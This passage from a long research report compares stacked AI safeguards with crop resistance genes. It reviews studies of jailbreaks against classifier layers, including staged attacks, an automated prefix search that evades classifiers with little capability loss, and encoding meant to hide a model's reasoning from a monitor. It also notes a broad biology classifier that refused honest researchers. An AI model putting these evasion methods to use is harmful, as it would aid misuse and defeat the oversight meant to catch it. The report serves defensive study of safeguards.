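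Two other results support the same conclusion. While preparing one of the attacks, the researchers found changes that defeated both classifiers at once, but excluded them so that the attack would still have to search for a way past the single-query check. They also tried grouping queries by the classifier's internal representations. They expected this to create a conflict for the attacker, because queries would need different representations to escape the grouping, while the search needed queries that were borderline for the classifier. The redesigned attack still had a high success rate, perhaps because very different queries can be equally borderline. Any trade-off was too weak to stop the attack.

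The test has several limits:

- The defender had no account data, so it could not link queries by user or ban anyone.
- The main runs of the attack that avoids grouping used the defender's own settings to predict how the defence would group queries. When the attacker had to predict the groups with a different model, success was still 89% to 91%.
- The defences were general-purpose models following written instructions. Classifiers trained for the task might do better.
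- An attack counted as successful if the defence let the harmful request through. The researchers did not check whether a protected model would have answered it.
- Only one of the 35 requests concerned chemical or biological harm.

The stateful defence also blocked 3.5% of honest queries when nobody was attacking, compared with 0.35% for the stateless classifier. Attackers could raise that share by getting the system to block ordinary topics. With only 250 queries, or 0.1% of all traffic, they raised it by 5.2 percentage points. Sabolić and colleagues expect that better instructions for the second model could lower the 3.5% rate, but they did not test this.

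### Limiting and banning accounts

Account bans could penalise each failed attempt, but they work poorly if the developer cannot tell which accounts the same person controls. Three accounts that each ask for one harmless-looking part of a harmful task may belong to three strangers or to one attacker, and the requests can look identical in both cases.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem for an ideal defender that sees every request and knows exactly what each answer could contribute to a harmful task. If the attacker follows a fixed plan without retrying, this defender can do well as long as honest users with similar requests return through accounts it recognises, because the attacker's new accounts then stand out. If honest users also arrive through new accounts, the defender can block more attacks only by blocking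 more honest users. Once attackers can retry and learn from what passes, their success approaches 100% as retries increase, for any fixed low limit on wrongly blocked requests.

The harmful tasks in this study needed about four requests each. If a defence cannot distinguish those requests from honest ones and is allowed to block only 1% of honest ones, it also blocks only about 1% of the attacker's. All four requests then get through about 96% of the time, even if the attacker never retries.

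In the experiments, an attacker who learned from the system's decisions completed 99.4% of tasks, compared with 47.2% for one who kept to a fixed plan. Sun and colleagues conclude that effective defences need more than the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

Making new accounts expensive would hinder automated searches most. The search by Davies and colleagues took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. The researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they expect that ordinary accounts would have lost access after repeated flags. If the classifier flagged one query in ten and the developer banned an account after ten flags, the search against Anthropic's classifiers would use up 6,600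 accounts. At $5 each, these would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries.

A skilled person with a staged attack would suffer much less. If the attack takes 300 attempts and the system flags nearly every one, the attacker would lose about 30 accounts under the same rule. That is a nuisance for a criminal group, though it might stop someone acting alone.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much time bans add to an attack. Testers keep their accounts during the main evaluation, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate team estimates this added time by trying to get around the developer's identity checks. If a search takes 7 hours and would have led to 20 bans, and each new account takes 2 hours to obtain, the total is 47 hours.

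Developers can also charge for failed attempts. Anthropic bills users for some requests that its classifiers refuse, partly "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The charge probably deters few attackers by itself, because the cost per query in the search against Anthropic's classifiers averaged about a twentieth of a cent.

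Such penalties also make false alarms more serious. If a classifier wrongly flags 3.5% of ordinary queries, an honest user who sends 1,000 of them gets about 35 flags, well over the limit if users are banned after ten. At 0.35%, the same user gets three or four. Developers therefore need either very accurate flags or a human review before each ban.

### Repairing layers during the search

A staged attack also relies on the layers staying the same. If a developer changes one of three layers during the search, the attacker has to solve that layer again but can keep the other two solutions. In the example, this takes about 100 more attempts, while changing all three layers at once adds 300. Developers could therefore retrain classifiers regularly rather than wait until they discover a complete jailbreak.

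Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives one example of how long a repair takes. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the technique only gave access to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic had suspended access to the model, so attackers could not exploit it during those 18 days, but a developer that kept its model running would have been exposed throughout. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

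Repairing a safeguard can stop a known technique without stopping the search that produces new ones. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of work by Davies and colleagues, warns that improving classifiers alone may not be enough against automated searches, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed defences against this particular search. The skill required is another barrier, at least for now, since a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the method even with the Institute's help.

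Developers sometimes have to repair a layer because it blocks too much. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting its rules and retraining it to allow more harmless uses. Starting with a broad classifier let Anthropic release the model sooner, but honest biologists faced unnecessary refusals until the new version was ready.

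Developers also have to decide which partial jailbreaks to fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating if it becomes materially more dangerous when combined with other unfixed ones. This makes sense if attackers work in stages. A trick that defeats one layer may look minor by itself, but a developer that fixes only complete jailbreaks would let attackers keep much of their progress.

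## Whether evading safeguards costs attackers capability

An attacker who gets past every layer still needs a useful answer. If disguising a request well enough to fool the safeguards also confuses the model, the attacker must choose between getting caught and getting poor help. The crop prediction depends on this kind of trade-off, and people who disagree about layering disagree mainly about whether it exists. If the trade-off is large and unavoidable, stacked safeguards should slow attackers more than the number of layers suggests. If attackers can avoid it, the layers delay them only by the time it takes to defeat each one. Researchers have measured this possible trade-off better than any other, using the jailbreak tax, which is the drop in the quality of a model's answers after a jailbreak.

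### Why researchers use harmless questions

Many jailbreak tests measure only whether the model's response is harmful. According to *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), this overestimates how often attacks succeed, because elaborate jailbreaks often make the answer stray from the original request. The paper sorts responses into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and real successes.

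Sorting answers this way is difficult for questions about building weapons, because only an expert can tell good instructions from bad ones and outside researchers rarely have an unguarded version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, then jailbreaking the models and marking their answers.

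The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. They instructed some models not to discuss the subject and gave others extra training to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded harmless sums to sound dangerous, so that "1 + 1" became one bomb plus one bomb. Because odd wording alone could lower accuracy, they compared the results with a version about unicorns and magic potions.

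The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

Nikolić and colleagues calculate jailbroken accuracy only from the questions the model answers. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right. After a jailbreak, it answers 500 of them and gets 300 of those right, or 60%. The tax is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%. The 500 refusals lower the attack's success rate but don't affect the tax.

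### Large losses that some attacks avoid

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model. The loss of accuracy, or "jailbreak tax", ranged from almost nothing to 92% and was highest for attacks in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, these attacks got answers to more than 99% of the reworded sums, but jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26%. In one example, a model gave detailed working but answered 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. A novice following instructions for a weapon might not notice such an error.

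Other attacks reduced accuracy very little. One told the model to disregard the instruction to refuse and lost no accuracy, so getting past a refusal does not in itself make the answer worse. Filling the prompt with examples of a compliant model also preserved most of the accuracy, though on the biology questions this attack got answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama less than a fifth of the time. Across the eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation between how often an attack succeeded and how much accuracy was lost. They also found that larger models did not lose less accuracy and that harder mathematics problems did not increase the loss.

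These models had only refusals to protect them. Cunningham and colleagues looked at attacks of the kind that had beaten Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers. These attacks scatter the request through other text and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The lower score is only a little better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

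Two broadly similar attacks reduced capability by very different amounts, which suggested to Cunningham and colleagues that attackers could find others that reduce it less.

### Stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, which applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Nineteen encoded the request, and the other nine used methods such as role-play, false instructions and strings of text found automatically.

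The researchers used five multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. For each combination of model, jailbreak and test, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the baseline. They counted any answer they could not extract as wrong.

The table gives the average loss over all five tests and the scores on two of them. The averages for the four middle rows are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

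| Model | Average loss | Hard science questions, without and with a jailbreak | Cloning problems, without and with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 64.6% and 39.1% | 57.6% and 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 70.2% and 51.4% | 63.6% and 44.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 74.2% and 56.6% | 66.7% and 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 83.3% and 68.5% | 75.8% and 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 85.9% and 70.9% | 75.8% and 62.7% |
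| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 7.7% | 92.4% and 87.3% | 97.0% and 73.2% |

Most of the remaining loss in the last row comes from the cloning problems, which test how to cut and join pieces of DNA. Without them, the average loss would be about 3.5%. The cloning scores without a jailbreak are all consistent with a test of only 33 questions, so the measured loss on cloning is rather uncertain.

An attacker probably cares more about how capable the jailbroken model still is than about the percentage of capability it lost. On every test, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort did better than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Jailbreaking therefore set the attacker back by roughly one or two models, and the next release could make up the difference.

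Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 could read four codes that Haiku 4.5 could not, and that models that decoded more successfully also answered more accurately. From Sonnet 4 onwards, attacks that used no code already reduced capability only slightly.

This may also explain why Nikolić and colleagues saw no benefit from larger models. In the attacks that reduced capability most, another model rewrote the request, and a stronger target cannot recover details lost in the rewrite. Zhu and colleagues tested only fixed templates, not attacks of that kind. The fall from 92% in one paper to 7.7% in the other therefore doesn't show how the capability loss from any single attack has changed.

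The results for coded attacks may also understate how much capability attackers lose. The strongest models often did best when asked to write out the decoded question before answering it. A classifier that reads the whole exchange would have the decoded question in its input, so an attacker might have to give up this method and lose more capability. Zhu and colleagues measured capability loss separately from evasion, and most of their 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

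### Reasoning and long tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 21.8% across the models on the test that depended most on reasoning, and by 12.0% on the one that depended least on it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that following a complicated jailbreak uses some of the capacity the model needs for reasoning. They call the pattern suggestive because it is based on five tests that also differ in other ways.

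Length is one of those differences. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt generally reduced the model's capability more. On the cloning problems, the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens, and the model may have lost accuracy simply because it had so much to decode.

Real misuse could involve more steps than answering a multiple-choice question, and small losses in accuracy can compound across them. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it finishes the task about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak reduces the accuracy of each step by 5%, to about 90%, the model finishes 36% of the time. If it reduces accuracy by a third, to about 63%, the model finishes about 1% of the time. An attacker who can check each step and try again would lose much less.

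Zhu and colleagues tested nine jailbreaks on biology research tasks in which the model searched the web and gave instructions to copies of itself. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, which scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak, it lost an average of 40% of that score, and the losses ranged from 1.7% for a simple code to 75.6%.

At first the model decoded the request and then worked in plain language, which a monitor would have caught. The researchers therefore gave it examples of how to keep its notes and instructions encoded, but it still reverted to plain language in between a quarter and three quarters of its turns. Keeping everything encoded might have reduced its capability more, though a better-designed attack might have reduced it less.

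This is perhaps the best sign of a trade-off that developers could use. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models translated a code accurately but reasoned badly when they had to write their reasoning in it. If a monitor checks the model's reasoning as well as its answer, the attacker may have to disguise both. *AI Security Leaderboard* also recommends screening the reasoning, though its reason is that each layer can cover gaps in the others.

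### The attack that evaded the classifier at little cost

To compare evasion with capability loss directly, Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests and checked whether Anthropic's latest classifier blocked the exchange. They tested the three models that Anthropic protects with such classifiers. The table groups the results by type of attack.

| Type of attack | Share that evaded the classifier | Capability lost |
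|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Best attack using false instructions | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Heavy encoding | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Close to 0% | Varied widely |

Attackers who used heavy encoding to evade safeguards lost much of the model's ability. The automated search by Davies and colleagues largely avoided this loss, lowering accuracy by only 2% on Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The search finds a string to put in front of the question, which stays in plain language, so the model has nothing to decode. Zhu and colleagues think the string misleads the classifier while the model ignores it.

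The evasion rates are approximate because each is based on only 25 requests. Even if all 25 get through, the true rate could be as low as 89%, which would still be very high for an attack that sacrifices so little capability.

The researchers also tested whether strings that fooled the classifier better made the answers worse. They compared 135 strings from one run of the search and found almost no relationship, with a correlation of −0.07. The test used one model and one set of questions, and only six strings were in the group that fooled the classifier best, so it could have missed a small decline in answer quality. The result does not support the idea that attackers who optimise harder against the classifier must accept worse answers.

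The automated attack reduced the model's capability much more in the agentic test than on single questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the text they placed at the start of the model's reply, which distracted the model from the task, and they expect an attacker could adapt this text.

### Why an average trade-off may not limit the best attack

Suppose attackers know three jailbreaks, A, B and C, and someone then discovers a fourth, D. We can roughly measure how much useful help each jailbreak yields by multiplying the share of requests that get through by the share of the model's capability that remains.

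| Attack | Evades the safeguards | Capability kept | Useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 98% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 65% | 59% |
| D | 95% | 97% | 92% |

With only the first three attacks, every gain in evasion reduces capability. These attacks form a frontier, the set of attacks that no other attack beats on both measures. D beats B and C on both, so it moves the frontier almost to the corner where an attacker gives up neither evasion nor capability.

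Evasion and capability are still negatively correlated across the four attacks, at about −0.4, and the average capability loss is 15%. A developer who relied on that average would expect attackers to lose noticeable capability, but an attacker who has attack D loses only 3%.

One attack that evades the safeguards with little loss of capability is therefore enough to show that a trade-off is avoidable for a given system. Showing that it is unavoidable is much harder, because even if a hundred attacks all lose a lot of capability, there might be one that doesn't that nobody has found yet.

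Averages still matter for attackers who cannot use the best method. The automated search may take more skill and queries than many of them can manage. Someone limited to codes copied from a forum may well face the steep trade-off in the first three rows.

A trade-off that applies to most attacks can also lengthen the search. If only 1 in 100 evasive attacks leaves the answer intact, an attacker who finds evasive attacks at random needs about 100 of them to get one that does. In the run by Zhu and colleagues, however, the strings generally left the answers intact, so this did not lengthen the search.

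### How this differs from the crop model

In the model by Bourget and colleagues, every mutation that helps one trait harms the other by half as much. A rough equivalent for jailbreaks is the share of capability an attack loses divided by the share of requests that evade the classifier. This ratio is about 0.4 to 0.6 for heavy encoding, close to the crop model's 0.5, and about 0.05 at most for the automated search. The similarity for heavy encoding is probably a coincidence. The ratio also describes finished attacks, whereas the crop model describes the effect of each successive mutation.

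The larger difference is that no mutation in the crop model's trade-off scenario avoids the trade-off. If a few did, strains carrying them would probably take over, and the trade-off would delay the pathogen only until those mutations appeared. The AI measurements look more like a scenario with such exceptions.

The traits also differ, because the plant's defences suppress both of the pathogen's abilities, whereas a safeguard that blocks requests does not make the model less capable. The attacker starts with a fully capable model and loses some of that capability by disguising the request. This is a little like the fitness that some pathogens lose when they overcome a resistance gene. A trade-off between evading one safeguard and evading another would match the crop prediction more closely.

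### Other possible trade-offs

Researchers have less evidence about conflicts between layers, where evading one layer makes another harder to evade. The adapted attacks by Sabolić and colleagues showed the opposite of a conflict, and the interference that McKenzie and colleagues reported was again a loss of answer quality. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test for such conflicts in a commercial system.

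A jailbreak that works on many requests might be easier to detect, because the attacker keeps using the same trick. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, most of the universal jailbreaks found by combining known techniques at random worked in only one of five areas of misuse. An expert's combinations worked in three or more areas much more often and had higher success rates. A skilled attacker can therefore gain breadth without becoming less successful. Whether broad jailbreaks are easier to detect has not been measured. One run of the automated search produced 135 different strings, so blocking a string after its first use might not help much.

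Combining more techniques also has limits. *AI Security Leaderboard* allowed only one encoding per attack, because models often can't understand text that has been encoded several times. Some of the other techniques it added made attacks less successful. These results fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that attackers lose more capability with longer jailbreaks, but an attacker can still use a short one.

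Attackers may also face a trade-off in how much they let the model reason. Opus 4.6 lost less capability at maximum effort, so an attacker would want the model to reason for as long as possible. But *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, because they have more chances to recognise the attack and a monitor has more to read. No published experiment seems to have measured both effects together.

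A jailbreak may also stop working sooner if attackers share it widely, since developers tend to fix public jailbreaks first. For this reason, the same researchers adapted public prompts instead of copying them. They did not measure how quickly a prompt stops working after it becomes public.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks could eventually provide better data. It scores each jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can obtain it. If reviewers published many ratings, researchers could see which qualities rarely occur together. The ratings would cover only jailbreaks that had been found and reported, so a rare combination might still be possible.

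### Whether developers should count on the tax

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. If jailbroken models were much less capable, a developer could argue in its safety case that even a successful attack would provide limited help. Anthropic wrote in an earlier analysis of its safeguards against weapons-related misuse that successful jailbreaks "can substantially degrade model capabilities". It also relied on evidence that its safeguards increased the time and skill an attack required.

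Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, now recommend that risk assessments assume a jailbroken model keeps its abilities unless tests of that particular model, jailbreak and task show otherwise. The evidence supports this advice for question answering, where one attack was highly evasive and barely reduced the model's capability. The evidence is weaker for long tasks, but a developer would still need much better tests before relying on the 40% figure.

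The advice also rests on the assumption that losses on harmless science questions resemble losses on harmful ones. That seems reasonable for coded questions, since the model has to decode the text whatever its subject. It is less certain for open-ended instructions, where the model has no list of options to choose from.

No published study appears to have challenged the advice or measured the tax on the models that have replaced Opus 4.6, such as Claude Fable 5. Zhu and colleagues expect later models to lose even less. *AI Security Leaderboard* does test newer models, and counts an answer as a success only if it contains at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area, and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many attacks on newer models therefore produce fairly detailed answers. But the lists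 came from a different model's answers, and the researchers had no unguarded versions of Grok or Gemini for comparison, so the results do not measure the tax.

Developers can also reduce the help attackers get, as Anthropic did when it sent biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. This works only when the attack is detected, so one that evades the classifier would still get the stronger model's answer.

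## How attackers' adaptation differs from a pathogen's evolution

In the crop model by Bourget and colleagues, the pathogen adapts by small random steps, and a trade-off slows it by making those steps less productive.

People who attack AI systems don't have to adapt one step at a time. They can write an attack meant to get past several layers at once and, if it works, share it with thousands of others the same day. A critic could fairly conclude that the crop model is no guide to AI safeguards, since attackers lack the limits that cause the delays in that model.

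Some of the reasoning still holds despite this objection, because it does not depend on how the adversary searches. An attack on three layers has to meet three conditions, and fewer attacks meet all three than meet any one of them. If two of the conditions conflict, even fewer will work. Someone who plans may find a rare attack much sooner than random mutation would, but planning does not help if no attack meets all three conditions. The crop comparison is therefore more useful for choosing which layers to combine than for predicting how long the combination will last. How long it lasts depends on several differences between attackers and pathogens, some of which favour the developer.

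### Planning several changes at once

Selection does not preserve a mutation that is useless on its own, but a person can keep a partial solution because it might be useful later.

Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this in July 2025, when they examined ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), they found two software flaws that they at first thought useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. The attack threatened the agent's users and was not a jailbreak for misuse, but someone planning a jailbreak could combine weaknesses in the same way.

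Attackers can also extend a partial success to a harder setting. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's account of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Fable 5. The Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days.

Planning greatly shortens even a search without feedback. Suppose an attacker has 20 plausible ideas for getting past each layer, one idea for each layer works, and the ideas combine freely. Two layers allow 400 combinations, which a program could try quickly even if every refusal looked the same, and three layers allow 8,000. Each layer still multiplies the work, as each gene in a pyramid does, but by 20 instead of the 10 million in the downy mildew simulations with the low mutation rate. Layers are therefore less durable against people who plan than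 the crop model implies.

Secrecy can restore some of the difference. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of classifier a company uses might need to try 200 ideas for each layer instead of 20, or 8 million combinations for three layers. Secrecy doesn't help breeders, because a fungus adapts to a resistance gene without any information about it.

### What a failed attempt costs

A pathogen population can lose billions of spores and still spread, and attackers can also fail often with little loss. The two differ more in how defenders can use those failures. A breeder learns nothing from a spore that dies on a leaf, but a developer can train a classifier on a failed prompt, link it to other queries, ban the account or investigate the person behind it.

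Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. By the end, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. But it had switched off bans for the testers, so the exercise did not show whether a ban would have come before the attack was ready.

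Layers that record and punish failed attacks should last longer than the crop model implies, because plants in that model don't learn from the strains they stop. Attackers can undo much of this advantage by testing their attacks where the defender can't see them fail.

### Practising on weaker systems

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes the transfer of jailbreaks between models to similarities in how the models represent text internally. An attacker can therefore develop a jailbreak on an unmonitored model and then try it on the target. McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack worked on a third of requests even when they developed it entirely on a stand-in model.

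A weaker system might help attackers most if it shares a safeguard with the target. Suppose a company protects its best model with classifiers A and B, and its cheapest model with A alone. Someone who gets past A on the cheapest model sees useful answers at once, so they know the method works and have only B left to get past on the best model. The cheapest model would be like a crop variety that carries one gene of a pyramid, which lets the pathogen adapt to the genes one at a time.

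This is an inference, and the AI case could be worse for the defender. A small field of the single-gene variety adds little risk, because a pathogen strain usually has to multiply on that variety before a second mutation becomes likely. But a single attacker with one account on the cheap model could learn enough.

Old attacks sometimes work on newer systems. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports tests by 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks. Of the jailbreaks it knew, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The drop suggests that most attacks failed against the stronger safeguards, though 11 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. The counts don't show whether the attacks that still worked beat a component that the three models share.

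Differences between models should limit how much this kind of practice helps. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li set AI attackers against AI agents in 21 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates (8.3% and 11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. In that scenario, practice on one model would be a poor guide to attacking the other.

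An experiment could test the stepping-stone idea. Two groups of attackers would practise for the same number of hours, one against a weak system protected by classifier A and the other against an equally weak system protected by an unrelated classifier. Both groups would then attack a system protected by A and B. If the first group needed far fewer attempts, the shared classifier would be a stepping stone, and the company would have good reason to use a different classifier on its cheap model. Company logs could supply weaker evidence, for example if new ways past A tended to appear on the cheap model some days before the better model. Nobody appears to have published either test.

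### How attackers copy jailbreaks

The rust that overcame the poplar resistance R7 took several years to spread through France. A jailbreak can reach other countries in seconds, but people still have to find it and choose to use it.

The best data on that choice come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect virtual bank accounts with instructions to a language model. They try to trick one another's models into granting access, and can read the full text of every attack on their own accounts. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024 to measure how often players who received an attack used the same text against someone else within a week.

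| What the attack did to the player who received it | Reused within a week |
|---|---|
| Broke in | 10.0% |
| Revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| Nearly broke in | 1.0% |
| Failed | 0.72% |
| Never reached this player, but was in use against similar ones | 0.03% |

Players copied attacks quickly and selectively. When they reused a successful attack within two weeks, they did so within a day 81% of the time. Texts that players had received before first using them made up 9% of the attacks in the main comparison but 23% of the successful break-ins. These texts worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. Selection in a pathogen population also makes successful variants more common, because they leave the most copies, but this takes many generations.

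Players also learned from attacks that almost worked. After 58% of near misses, the same attacker broke into the account within an hour. The attacker reused the same text in only 22 of those 5,573 cases. Some of these attackers may have succeeded only because they kept trying. But a person can recognise a near miss and edit it, whereas a spore that almost infects a leaf leaves no offspring, so evolution can't build on the attempt.

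Even so, easy copying did not turn many people into attackers. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six began with a text they had received. Most players who reused attacks were already attacking often. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe the technique behind an attack without displaying its full text.

The game encouraged attacks and gave players working texts directly, and most of the defending models were versions of GPT-3.5. Real attackers have to look for jailbreaks, though some have organised help. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

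The jailbreaks in use also change as users move from one to the next. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts spanning ten months of 2023. Some came from online forums. For the rest, the researchers used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate which prompts people would choose each day. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The decline was slow, but the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to beat this detector. An adaptive attacker could make it fail much faster.

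Sharing has a disadvantage for attackers, because a popular jailbreak gives developers many examples to learn from. A jailbreak that works on many requests may also be easier to detect. Piet and colleagues built a second detector that takes a suspicious prompt, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks whether a model answers them. A jailbreak that worked on only one request would escape this check. The detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than a regularly retrained detector did, but it caught some new kinds that the retrained detector missed. Copying makes a stack less durable in the days after someone finds a way through, but it probably also shortens the time each jailbreak works.

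### Differences in skill

A layer can stop almost all attackers and still fail against a few experts. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), simple one-prompt jailbreaks fail more often as models improve, but attackers who adapt to each refusal remain a credible threat.

Pathogen strains also differ in ability, but they can't share it with unrelated strains the way an attacker can publish a jailbreak for others to use. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for publication by scoring the skill needed to use a jailbreak separately from how easily someone can obtain it. A jailbreak that took an expert months to develop scores low on ease of obtaining while it is secret and high once it is public.

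For example, suppose 990 novices and 10 experts attack a system. Each novice has a 1% chance of success and each expert has a 50% chance, so about 10 novices and 5 experts succeed. A new layer then cuts each novice's chance to 0.1% but doesn't affect the experts, so the number of successful attackers falls from about 15 to about 6. If one expert then publishes a prompt that works half the time for anyone, the number rises to about 500.

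The layer is durable against novices only as long as experts keep their methods private or developers quickly block published ones. A test that reports one success rate for all attackers would not show this. CNAS proposes that the US government judge jailbreaks partly by "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce them. Its scale runs from a single sophisticated team, to groups that share methods, to an openly published technique, to an openly published prompt.

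### Turning to another model or topic

Spores land where the wind carries them, and those that land on a resistant plant usually die. A field of resistant plants can therefore reduce an epidemic by removing spores. A well-defended AI model removes few attackers, because someone it refuses can use another model.

Other models can be much easier to attack. Davies reports that his team at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' newest models and about five hours for others. He has seen far less progress in safeguarding models whose weights attackers can download and modify. Attackers can also stay with a well-defended model and switch to a topic that its strongest safeguards don't cover.

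Displacement makes safeguard layers look more durable than they would under constant attack. If most attackers leave a model for others, its developer will find fewer new jailbreaks, and the safeguards may last for years. But total misuse across models could stay the same, so durability alone is a poor measure of protection, as it is for weak crop resistance.

Layers prevent the most harm when the protected model can do something that others cannot. Anthropic found no such ability exposed by the bypass that Amazon researchers reported for Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration in the report. Even a perfect safeguard on Fable 5 would have withheld little from an attacker in that case. Anthropic's severity scale therefore compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, and rates it as informational if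 it adds nothing to them.

### How quickly developers repair safeguards

Breeding a new crop variety takes years, and farmers then have to plant it, whereas a developer can replace a classifier for every user at once. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large language model is slow and expensive, so developers can update a separate classifier against new attacks much sooner than the model itself. The plant never changes in the crop model, so the speed of these updates is the clearest reason to expect AI safeguard layers to last longer than the crop model implies.

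OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, while the repair of Fable 5's safeguards took over two weeks. Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

Regular retraining may be enough when attacks change gradually. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels for the previous week's prompts. It missed 0.3% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts, and training on human labels did no better. The method depends on slow change, because a detector that misses an entirely new kind of attack will label it harmless and then be trained on that mistake.

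Tensor Trust shows how incomplete a repair can be. After a break-in, the account's owner returned within a week only 27% of the time. When owners returned, they changed their defence within an hour in 32% of cases and within a week in 78%. Similar attacks then succeeded 22% of the time, down from 52%, while their success against other players barely changed. The exact text from the break-in still worked 36% of the time. The players were amateurs writing instructions for old models, so companies would probably do better, but the result is a reason to test a repair against variants of the attack before considering the flaw fixed.

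Developers also have to learn of a jailbreak before they can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often have no good way to tell them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has no disclosure programme for jailbreaks and says that fixing them takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

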